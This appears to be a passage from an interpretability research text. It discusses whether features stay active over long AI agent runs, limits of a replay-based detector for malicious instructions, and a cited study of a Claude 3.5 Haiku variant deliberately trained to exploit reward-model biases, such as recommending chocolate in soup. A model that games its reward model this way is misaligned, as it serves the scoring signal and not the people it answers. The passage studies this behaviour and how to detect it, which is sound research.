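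In this approach, a separate language model reads the transcript, and its features serve as labels for the text. If the same feature is active at turns 5 and 60, the agent probably wrote similar things at both points. That doesn't show that the agent's own activations contained the feature, or that the feature influenced either action. Luo and colleagues' detector for malicious instructions had the same limitation, because it replayed agent runs through Gemma. Leaving out tool results also removes most of the text in many agents' contexts, including the passages where a retrieval head would have to find information.

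Some features in a model's activations may persist because they depend on the format of the conversation. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Features for these biases were active in every dialogue between a human and an assistant, even when the biases weren't relevant. In one example, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, and suppressing the features changed its answer to vegetables.

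An agent's context usually keeps the markers of who is speaking, so features like these could plausibly stay active for a whole run. But the examples were short, and the features affected the chocolate answer less than other paths did. To test persistence, researchers would have to record the agent's own features during a run and suppress the same feature at an early and a late turn, keeping the question and format the same. If the feature was active at both turns but suppressing it changed only the early answer, the model would still represent the concept but no longer use it in the same way.
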